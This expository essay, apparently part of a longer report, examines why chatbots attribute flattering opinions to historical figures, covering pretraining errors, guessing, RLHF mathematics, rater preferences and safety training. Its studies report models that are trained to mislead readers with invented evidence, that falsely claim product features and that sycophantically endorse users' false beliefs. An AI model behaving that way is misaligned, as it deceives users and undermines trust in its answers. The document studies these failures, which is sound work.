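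Opinions can be misattributed as well as quotations. At the convention that drafted the American Constitution in 1787, the fiercest opponent of slavery was probably Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania. Ten years earlier, he and John Jay had tried and failed to get a statement in favour of ending slavery into New York's first constitution. But most people associate the Founders' talk of liberty with Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal and enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime. Jefferson did criticise slavery in writing, so an answer about the Founders who objected to it should include him and mention that he enslaved people. But he was in Paris during the convention, and a model that relied on how often a name appears near words like "liberty" could easily list him among those who fought slavery at the convention.

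### From a common error to a likely answer

Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next. To use invented numbers, if 90 pages in the training text name Voltaire as the source of the free-speech line and 10 name Hall, a model that has learned this text well will answer "Voltaire" about 90% of the time. Answering "Hall" every time would be more accurate, but pretraining would penalise the model for it because it would predict the text less well.

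A base model's attribution also depends on the kind of document it seems to be continuing. The model is even more likely to name Voltaire if the prompt looks like the start of a page of inspirational quotations, but it may well name Hall, the correct source, if the prompt looks like the start of an article about misquotations.

TruthfulQA, the test on which InstructGPT did so much better than GPT-3, measures this sort of error. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, including a group about misquotations. In the original 2021 results, the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, perhaps because they had learned the popular falsehoods more thoroughly. Those models are obsolete, but they are useful here because most had never been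 through preference training.

Whether a copied error counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. *Innovation* (2026) uses a mathematical framework in which a fact is any statement in the body of documents from which the training text comes. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates only if it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, so if Wikipedia credited Gandhi with Lorrance's line, repeating the credit would not be a hallucination. This simplification is sensible for proving theorems, but a user who wants to know what Gandhi said needs a definition that depends on whether the statement is true.

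Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat copied errors as a case of "garbage in, garbage out". They also note that post-training (all training after pretraining) reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This is evidence against blaming preference training for all flattering attributions. We should expect base models to repeat famous misquotations, at least, more often than post-trained models do.

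Copying from training text explains false attributions to Gandhi better than those to Jefferson Davis. There is plenty of flattering text about Davis, including his own 1881 memoir, in which he insisted that slavery was only incidental to the Civil War and not its cause. A base model trained on this book and its many imitators could easily portray Davis as having fought for states' rights. But Davis also defended slavery in the memoir, and nobody seems to have circulated the claim that he believed all individuals should be free, so a base model would need something besides copying to produce that reply.

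### Guessing when the text runs out

The main result of Kalai and colleagues is that a base model would make mistakes even if its training text contained none. They show this by comparing the task of producing true statements with the task of recognising them.

Imagine a pile of statements about people's birthdays. Half are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. The task is to sort them, and we can use the language model itself as the sorter, by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the model can't sort the statements well, it can't reliably produce true ones either. The relationship is:

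error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

The error rate on the left is the share of the model's own statements that are false. The fraction is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies at the threshold. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

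If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from a wrong one, so its error rate in sorting these statements is close to one half. Doubling that gives a rate close to one, so nearly every date it produces for such people will be wrong.

The theory also gives a rough estimate of how often this will happen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's idea that when many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to have missed some.

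A base model imitates its training text, so it will say "I don't know" only about as often as the text does, even though always saying it would avoid all these errors. Writers have little reason to publish the sentence "Abraham Lincoln left no recorded opinion on animal rights". But they have attributed "I am in favor of animal rights as well as human rights" to him, although nobody has found it in anything he wrote. When a historical figure left no recorded opinion on a question, the training text may therefore contain several confident claims about what the figure thought and no statement that the opinion is unrecorded.

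Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model's wrong guesses about them should not systematically make anyone look better. Wrong guesses about opinions might, because one opinion often helps predict another. Abolitionists often supported votes for women, for example, so someone who knows that a person was an abolitionist can make a decent guess about their view on suffrage. The simple formula is also much weaker for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer instead of 364. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

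A model guessing Lincoln's view of animal rights would probably draw on the other opinions people attribute to him. People write mostly about the opinions of his that they admire, such as his hatred of slavery, and comparatively little about his support for colonies of freed Black Americans abroad. A guess that continues this pattern will flatter him, and by the same reasoning a guess about Himmler will be unflattering. This is an inference from how prediction works, and Kalai and colleagues did not test it, but it suggests that guessing exaggerates reputations much as misquotation does.

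Guessing can also lead a model to portray Davis as a lover of freedom. If a model has learned little about a person, or if the prompt does little to bring out what it has learned, it may fall back on what public figures usually say when asked about their beliefs. Most public figures whose interviews are on the internet favour freedom and apologise for causing offence. A weak model asked to speak as Davis might therefore give the opinions of a modern politician. This would happen less as models learned more about Davis, whose views on slavery are easy to find.

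Later training could remove much of this guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models encourage it, because admitting ignorance scores no higher than a wrong answer. On a test that awards one point for a correct answer, a model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing. The researchers checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most, and its scoring guide may still rate an "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains something invented. Changing the scoring is an obvious remedy, but it has complications.

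The pressure to guess comes after pretraining, because developers want high scores on tests that reward answers over abstentions. It can arise without anyone preferring flattering answers, such as ones that portray Henry Ford as contrite rather than hateful. Rewarding guesses makes the model more likely to answer, but the content of its answers still depends on what it learned elsewhere.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

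Chatbots sometimes say that they don't know something, and researchers have partly worked out how. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to break the internal activity of language models down into many simpler components. Some components were active when the model was given the name of an athlete or film it could recall facts about, and others were active when it didn't recognise the name. They found these components in a base model, but manipulating them in the chat version changed how often it declined to answer. They concluded that chat training had probably repurposed an existing mechanism.

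Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in more detail. The researchers gave the model the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using an invented name and no conversation formatting, and it continued with "pickleball". A base model behaves this way because a sentence like that nearly always ends with a sport. When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, the model replied that it couldn't find a record of him.

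In conversations, the model declined to answer by default. A group of components was active for any question and led to an "I can't answer" reply. If the question was about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, components representing known people and known answers suppressed this default, and the model answered. To check that this was the cause, the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" components while asking about Batkin. The model then answered, quite consistently, that he played chess.

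The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model gave a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher at Anthropic, it answered that it couldn't name one with confidence. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known" components, and when the researchers suppressed these strongly enough, the model declined to answer about him too. Recognising the name was therefore enough to override the default, even though the model lacked the fact. Its guess was sensible, because the paper was in Karpathy's field.

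In these experiments, the researchers often had to change the components far more than they vary naturally to get a clear effect, and switching on the "unknown name" components wasn't enough to stop the model answering about Michael Jordan. They took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old, small model by late-2026 standards, and newer models may be better at distinguishing between recognizing a person and knowing a particular fact about them.

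Neither study tested questions about the opinions of historical figures, so what follows is an inference. A famous person with no recorded view on a topic looks like an ideal case for this failure. Lincoln's name must be among the most familiar in the training text, which should strongly suppress the model's default to decline. If the question is about animal rights, there is no genuine opinion to recall, so the model has to produce an answer from something else, most easily Lincoln's reputation or the fake quotation. If the question is about an obscure congressman of the 1850s, the unfamiliar name should leave the default in place.

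If this is right, a historical figure's fame should make models more accurate about the figure's documented opinions, but more likely to invent an opinion where none is documented. Documented opinions of famous people appear many times in the training data, and Kalai and colleagues point out that large models seldom make mistakes about facts that come up often, such as Einstein's birthday. A test limited to these opinions would find few errors and could miss the problem entirely.

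The model learns to decline questions when it is trained as an assistant, and this habit prevents errors that the base model would make. When a familiar name overrides the habit, the assistant guesses as the base model does. Preference training therefore didn't create the error, though it may have failed to fix it.

### How often current models guess

The best current models can decline to answer when they don't know, although some do it far more than others. *AA-Omniscience*, from the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, tests factual knowledge in fields including law, health, science and the humanities. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which also include those it answered partially or didn't attempt. A model that guessed at everything it didn't know, and was never partly right, would have a rate of 100%.

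Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is only 46. It must therefore have got about 22% of the questions wrong, around two-thirds of those it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon knew less but was much better at not answering when it didn't know. Its net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and only 5% wrong.

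This happens in more than one version of the model. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the release of Claude Fable 5, noted that the earlier model was also first for accuracy but only 15th at avoiding hallucination. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It therefore gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

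Even so, models have improved quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. A year later the top score was 54, even though a new version of the test had dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

These figures are limited evidence about what models attribute to Lincoln, for two reasons. First, all the questions have known answers, so declining shows that the model lacks a fact that someone else has. On a silent question, nobody has the answer, and the model needs to recognise that the record is empty. A model could be good at one and poor at the other. Second, most of the questions have nothing to do with anyone's moral reputation.

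Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, so guessing isn't inherent to the technology. Kalai and colleagues make the same point in theory by noting that a program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers' choices after pretraining have a large effect on how often a chatbot guesses.

### What a base model should show

If copying and guessing are enough to explain the flattering attributions, the base model should already lean toward flattery. One measure of this lean is the flattery skew, which is the number of flattering errors minus the number of damaging ones, divided by the total of both. The skew is 1 if every such error flatters, −1 if every such error damages, and zero if they balance. In the earlier example about Ford, preference training raised the skew from zero to 0.8. If the explanation from the training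 text is right, a real base model's skew should instead be well above zero before preference training.

Preference training can exaggerate an existing skew even if no one prefers the skewed answers, so a larger skew after training would not settle the question either. OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. When it gave an answer a 60% probability, the answer was right about 60% of the time. After reinforcement learning, its probabilities matched its accuracy less well.

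Suppose a base model is asked 100 times for Lincoln's opinion on a question the historical record doesn't answer, and it invents a flattering opinion 65 times and a damaging one 35 times. Its skew is 0.3. If later training makes the model always give its most likely answer, it will flatter Lincoln every time and the skew will be 1, even if no rater rewarded flattery. A user could get the same effect without further training by setting the base model to always choose its most probable answer. Comparisons between base and tuned models have to account for this effect.

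Copying and guessing should both exaggerate reputations, so a base model's errors should flatter Gandhi, King and Lincoln and damage Marie Antoinette and Stalin. The overall skew would then depend on which figures were tested, since a list of heroes would show strong flattery while a list of tyrants might show the reverse.

The replies that started the complaint don't fit this pattern well. Ford, Davis and Himmler are notorious for the very opinions that the app softened, and a model that exaggerated reputations would have made those opinions sound worse. Apologetic memoirs and company histories could account for some of the softening, as could a weak model's tendency to sound like a modern politician. But if a base model, given a fair prompt, states Davis's actual opinion of slavery, and the tuned version of the same model attributes to him a belief in freedom for all, then something that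 happened after pretraining caused the false attribution.

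## How preference training could favour the agreeable answer

If something after pretraining made a model flatter Jefferson Davis, the raters who compared its answers are an obvious possible cause. Raters affect the model only by picking one answer over another, and two calculations then use those picks to change it. These calculations can turn a mild preference for kind answers into a strong tendency, but they can just as easily train flattery out.

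### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a user asks whether Abraham Lincoln wanted political equality for Black Americans in 1858. One answer says that he did. The other reports that he denied any such purpose at Ottawa that year. Developers usually convert raters' choices between such answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

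P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

Here x is the question, y and y′ are two answers to it, and r(x, y) is the score that the reward model gives to answer y. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′, and exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding five points to both leaves the probability unchanged. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its scores to maximise the probability that the formula gives to the raters' choices. If raters choose the flattering answer about Lincoln 65 times in 100, the best-fitting gap is about 0.6 points in its favour.

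### From scores to a changed model

The next calculation changes the assistant. Training looks for the model with the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The best possible solution has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

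π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to question x, and π(y|x) is the probability after training. The starting model is usually one that has already learned to imitate example answers, so it is not a base model in the strict sense. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to": multiply each answer's old probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), add up the results to get a total Z, then divide each result by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. A small β makes the penalty weak and lets the scores move the model a long way.

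This is the best solution because the quantity that training maximises equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the trained model and the distribution in the formula. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two match. Direct preference optimization (DPO) targets the same solution by solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry model, where Z cancels out.

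An invented example illustrates how strong the effect can be. Suppose the starting model produces the flattering answer about Lincoln 30% of the time, the accurate answer 50% of the time, and an answer that the record doesn't settle the question 20% of the time. Let β be 0.5.

| Answer | Before | Reward | Multiplier | After | After, with the top two rewards swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 30% | 1.0 | 7.39 | 61% | 14% |
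| Accurate | 50% | 0.4 | 2.23 | 31% | 79% |
| "No record" | 20% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 8% | 6% |

The multiplier for the flattering answer is exp(1.0/0.5), or 7.39, and 0.30 × 7.39 is 2.22. The other two products are 1.11 and 0.30, so the total is 3.63 and the flattering answer's share is 61%. That is double its original share, although raters only mildly preferred it. A gap of 0.6 points means they chose it over the accurate answer about 65% of the time. With β at 2, the flattering answer's share would rise only to 37%, and with β at 0.1 it would pass 99%.

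Preference training favours whichever answer raters score higher, whether or not it is flattering. If raters score the accurate answer at 1.0 and the flattering one at 0.4, the same training cuts the share of flattering answers from 30% to about 14%.

The share of "no record" answers falls in both versions. This does no harm here, because Lincoln did leave a record. But when a figure left no record on a question, "no record" is the right answer, and raters who find it unhelpful would train a model to invent opinions, even if they had no wish to see anyone flattered.

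### When training makes a behaviour more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when this kind of training increases a behaviour. They were interested in sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled, but their theorem covers any behaviour that one can score. For something an answer either does or doesn't do, such as falsely flattering Lincoln, the result is:

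change in probability = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the probability of a flattering answer before training. m₁ is the average multiplier, exp(r/β), among the starting model's flattering answers, and m₀ is the average among all its other answers. (Shapira and colleagues use the reciprocal of this β, so 0.5 here is 2 in their notation.) Unless the starting model always flatters or never does, training makes flattery more likely exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. In the example, m₁ is 7.39 and m₀ is 2.02, so the probability of flattery rises by 31 percentage points, from 30% to 61%.

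After training, the average amount of any behaviour is the old average with each answer weighted by its multiplier, divided by the average multiplier, Z. Subtracting the old average gives the change, which is the average of the product of behaviour and multiplier, minus the product of their averages, all divided by Z. The numerator is the covariance of behaviour and multiplier, which measures whether the two rise together. A behaviour therefore becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to have larger multipliers. Sycophancy as a whole rises if this is true on average across the questions in which users signal a false belief.

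The factor p(1 − p) is small for Davis if the starting model flatters him in only 1% of its answers and gives his real opinion in the rest. The rewards from the example would then raise flattery to just 3%. For flattery to reach half of all answers at the same β, raters would have to choose the flattering answer about ten times in eleven. Preference training can easily shift a model that starts with split answers about Lincoln, but reversing a well-known fact about Davis takes either a strong preference among raters or a starting model that was already unreliable on that fact.

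The effect of light training depends on the average log-odds with which flattering answers beat the others, so flattery can become rarer even if raters usually prefer it. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, split equally among ten versions, and the other half are a single accurate answer. Nine of the flattering answers beat the accurate one 60% of the time, but the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of the time. Very light training would make flattery slightly rarer, because the tenth answer's heavy loss outweighs the nine small wins. Stronger training reverses the result, so a developer who tested only a lightly trained version would draw the wrong conclusion about it. At a β of 0.5, the crude answer almost disappears while the other nine gain, and flattery rises from 50% of answers to 67%.

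Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models meet the condition, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Picking from more replies made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement scored higher and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts.

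The theorem assumes that the reward model is fitted to unlimited data and that training reaches the exact optimum. Neither is true of real training. The test also used replies that the researchers had told a model to write. Still, the main empirical result is mixed, since the reward models scored the correction higher on most of the questions.

### What raters have rewarded

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took the first detailed look at raters' choices. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public collection in which crowdworkers chose between replies for Anthropic. The labels covered 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and the researchers measured how well each feature predicted the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best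 predictors, although no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen.

The same mixture appeared when Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote replies to 266 popular misconceptions. A persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception outscored a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still outscored it almost half the time. A correction about Lincoln would presumably score higher if it quoted what he said at Ottawa.

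Those results come from one company's data and from models long out of date. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared three collections of human judgments, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and separated cases where agreeing with the user was right from cases where it was wrong. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public, who ask a question and choose between two models' replies. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four replies, and its designers wanted it to capture differences in values. A language model graded how far each reply endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons won by the more agreeable reply minus the percentage won by the less agreeable one.

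| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and much of the preference for agreement came from claims that deserved it, as when a user was right about a fact. This weakens the simple explanation that people like flattery and models learn to supply it. But the +23.4 for Chatbot Arena is large, and it is relevant here because opinions of historical figures are often moral matters. Training on Chatbot Arena votes would push a model in a different direction on invalid moral claims than training on Community Alignment would.

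Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even when agreement in preference data is mostly deserved, a model trained on the data could learn a general link between agreeing and being rewarded, and so agree with false claims too. They audited the data but did not train models on it, so how often this happens is an open question.

The researchers trained models with AI judges. Claude Opus wrote grading instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, from a request that didn't mention sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions, and another on instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time,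 compared with 36.9% for the models trained for the opposites. The difference was small but in the same direction for all 20 values. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause problems, and 20 random values gave mixed results. A developer could clearly make a model more sycophantic by accident, simply by asking for kindness, but these figures can't show how often this has happened.

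### Answers that raters cannot check

Raters who prefer true answers can only reward the ones that look true to them. Checking a historical figure's opinion usually means finding the right letter or speech, which raters are unlikely to do for a comparison meant to take a few minutes.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Readers had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. After RLHF, readers approved more of the model's answers, but the model was barely more accurate. Training with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes raised the share of wrong answers that readers accepted from 46.7% to 70.2%, and training with one built from more careful judgments raised it from 41.0% to 65.1%. On programming problems, the share rose by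 18.3 percentage points. The trained model learned to pick out favourable evidence or make it up, and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions.

These readers had the passage in front of them and a bonus for being right. Someone comparing two answers about Lincoln normally has neither, and an invented quotation looks like a real one. But Wen and colleagues didn't find that the convincing errors had a moral slant, and a convincing falsehood could equally make Lincoln look worse.

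*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a question on which the historical record is silent. Models played a shop assistant, and a customer asked about a feature of the cheapest product. Sometimes the product had the feature, sometimes it lacked it, and sometimes the assistant had no information. After a small Llama model was trained with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction, its claims that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when it had no information, and its admissions that it didn't know fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. When the product lacked the feature, false claims that it had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

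When Liang and colleagues tested the model's estimates separately with multiple-choice questions, they found that its claims no longer reliably matched those estimates, so training had not simply confused it about the products. The errors also favoured what customers hope to hear, such as "yes, it has 5G". If users hope to hear that Lincoln cared about animals, the same training should lead a model to attribute that view to him. The comparison is limited because Liang and colleagues rewarded little besides immediate satisfaction, in a setting where the welcome answer was obvious, while commercial developers mix in many other kinds of training.

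In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly raters hold their preferences by asking 50 people to choose between AI replies and explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page secretly showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't object in 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen a sensible account of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". This doesn't prove that the original choices were random, but it suggests that many comparisons record a passing impression. When the question is about a dead person's beliefs, a decent and reasonable tone may be enough to determine which answer a rater prefers.

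### Sycophancy in current models

Models are still sycophantic on average, but the degree varies widely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88% before adding any information about the user. Adding a short user profile raised the rate for every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Several of these models are no longer the newest, but the 0.18% rate shows that a preference-trained assistant can avoid nearly all of this behaviour on such a test.

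There is also little sign that models are steadily becoming more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions, such as how to invest or donate, some after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a user's first inclination than against it. The researchers then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. These were about as sycophantic on average, with no upward trend over time. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, users found it less useful and less enjoyable. People may like roughly the amount of sycophancy they already get. That would limit how far their ratings could push a model towards sycophancy, but it wouldn't make current models neutral.

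It is not settled whether preference training caused this sycophancy, because earlier studies disagreed about whether base models have it too. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) traced part of the disagreement to how sycophancy was measured. A model changes its answer when the influence of a user's suggestion exceeds the lead its original answer had over the alternatives, so the number of changed answers depends on both. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately in 13 versions of five model families, from base models to finished assistants.

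The study found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. Base models largely didn't drop an answer because the user objected ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"), but every later version did. Some of those later versions had only learned to imitate example answers and had not yet had preference training, so preference training can't be the only source even of the second behaviour.

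### From pleasing users to praising the dead

All these measurements concern agreement with the person asking, while the complaint about chatbots concerns kindness to the dead.

The theorem still holds, under the same condition, if we replace "agrees with the user" with "makes the dead person look better than the record supports". But we lack evidence that raters reward replies that do this. The audits of human judgments by Sharma and colleagues and by Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not score how kindly a reply treated someone outside the conversation.

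Pleasing a user can also conflict with praising a third party. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when told that the user liked it, and harsher feedback when told that the user disliked it. Wu also cites research that could separate different kinds of sycophancy inside a model, which would allow training to strengthen one without changing another.

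Three routes from rater to flattered dead person look plausible, and they don't cover the same people.

The best-supported route is that the model accepts a false premise in the user's question. Sharma and colleagues gave assistants famous poems under the wrong poet's name and asked for an analysis. The assistants could identify the correct poets when asked directly, but they frequently went along with the mistake, in one case treating John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath. Sycophancy thus produced a false attribution to a dead person. Similarly, a user who asks "Why did Lincoln believe in full racial equality?" supplies a flattering attribution that the model can accept. However, models should accept damaging premises just as readily. Base models also defer to claims in a prompt, so preference training is only partly responsible.

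Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may also favour agreement partly because they share the user's misconception, and so prefer the answer that matches their own belief. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. Chatbot Arena works that way, and its large figure for invalid moral claims is consistent with the conjecture, but the three collections differ in too many other ways to test it. This is a serious possibility for historical figures, because many people believe that Lincoln wanted racial equality or that Gandhi said "Be the change you wish to see in the world." A rater who holds such a belief will, in good faith, mark the accurate answer as wrong, and the reward model will learn to favour the false one.

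That explanation fails for Davis, because few raters think that he believed in freedom for all. They would have to prefer the repentant Davis while knowing, or at least suspecting, that the portrayal was false. They might do so because they would rather not reward a chatbot for defending slavery in the first person, but that preference would be more about offensive speech than about Davis.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily. They could write flattering, accurate and damaging answers about the same named people, matched for length and tone, and score them with public reward models, much as Shapira and colleagues did for agreement. If the flattering answers scored highest for Lincoln but not for Davis, the likelier cause would be shared legends about Lincoln. If they scored highest for both, the likelier cause would be a general preference for decent-sounding opinions.

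### Did people use to be nicer?

Raters might also prefer flattering answers about historical figures because they think well of the past. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that pollsters had asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether morality was changing. A majority said it had got worse on 84% of the questions, and surveys in 59 other countries gave a similar result. But when pollsters asked people how their contemporaries behaved, for instance whether others had treated them with respect the day before, the answers hardly changed over the decades. Mastroianni and Gilbert concluded that the decline is probably an illusion.

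Their explanation combines two familiar biases. People pay more attention to bad news about strangers than to good news, which makes the present look grim. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, or become less painful, which makes the past look better than it was. This account predicts that people should perceive no decline over periods they can't remember. In a study of 387 people, respondents thought that others had become less kind since the respondents were born, but saw no decline in the 40 years before that.

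They still rated those earlier people highly. On a seven-point scale of how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were, respondents gave 5.05 to people living 40 years before their own birth and 4.27 to people in 2021. A rater who shared this view might find a gentle, fair-minded historical figure more believable than a cruel one, and choose the flattering answer because it seemed more accurate.

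Talking to a model trained only on old text can change the impression. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people in Britain and the United States to chat with either GPT-5.5 or Talkie, a vintage model (one trained only on text from before a chosen date, here 1930). Participants then tried to predict their model's moral judgments, for example on a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could already support the household. Before and after, they rated how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

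In the Talkie group, the rating for people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66. In the GPT-5.5 group, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today did not change significantly in either group. Before the conversation, the Talkie group had rated people today 0.80 points below people a century ago. This gap disappeared because participants came to think worse of the past after encountering an example of its opinions.

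Yakura and colleagues caution that the result can't be attributed to the date of the training text alone, because Talkie also differs from GPT-5.5 in size, style and ability. Talkie's answers also don't establish what people in 1930 believed. The experiment didn't ask either model about a historical figure. GPT-5.5 gave its own verdicts on moral questions, and there was no sign that talking to it made participants more nostalgic. The experiment does suggest that a 22-minute session can change how people see past morality, at least long enough to affect their answers to a questionnaire.

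A rater can overrate past people in general without overrating any particular one. For example, someone can think that Americans in 1860 were kinder than Americans today and also think that Davis was a villain. Mastroianni and Gilbert found that the illusion shrank or reversed when they asked about people whom respondents knew personally. Raters don't know Davis personally, but many know something about him, and that knowledge will usually influence them more than a vague impression of his century.

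The surveys also covered everyday kindness and honesty, whereas the disputed attributions are mostly about slavery, race, religion or sexuality. Many people see progress on those subjects. In the same survey data, 59% of respondents said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 50% said so of gay people. A rater might therefore expect a man of 1858 to be a better neighbour than people are now but to have worse opinions about race, and would then find the accurate answer about Lincoln easy to accept. Nostalgia should influence raters most when they have no other information about a person, as with an obscure congressman of the 1850s, and very little with Davis.

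## Safety training and role-play of historical persons

Raters may mark down a first-person defence of slavery because it is repellent to read. Safety training against hateful text relies partly on such judgments, so it could teach a model to soften the opinions of a bigot such as Jefferson Davis, even if no one wanted him flattered.

The formula for preference training shows how this could happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model asked to speak as Davis defends slavery in 85% of its replies, declines the role in 5%, and claims to believe in freedom for all in 10%. Raters take one point off any defence of slavery and score the other replies equally. If β, which sets how strongly training resists change, is 0.5, each defence of slavery keeps about a seventh of its weight. After rescaling, the model defends slavery 43% of the time, declines 19% of the time, and professes the false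 belief 38% of the time. The false belief is nearly four times as common as before, although no rater preferred it to a refusal. Training shifted probability from the accurate reply to the other replies in proportion to how common they already were.

Safety training is a better explanation for the Davis case than a preference among raters for flattering portrayals, because raters probably reject hateful speech much more strongly than they favour flattering history.

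### What a softened answer can look like

A safety-trained model that has to speak as Davis about slavery can avoid the offensive reply in several ways:

- **Refusal:** it declines to play him or to discuss the subject.
- **Disclaimer:** it states his opinion and adds a note condemning it.
- **Omission:** it talks about the rights of the states and never gets to slavery.
- **Invented regret:** its Davis admits that he was wrong to defend slavery.
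- **Invented humane belief:** its Davis has always thought that everyone should be free.

Only invented regret and invented humane belief involve a fabricated opinion, so only they count towards the flattery skew. A refusal is unhelpful but attributes nothing to Davis, and a disclaimer can accompany an accurate answer. Omission sanitizes his views without inventing new ones. Grouping all five together as "softening" would produce a high count but reveal little about false attribution.

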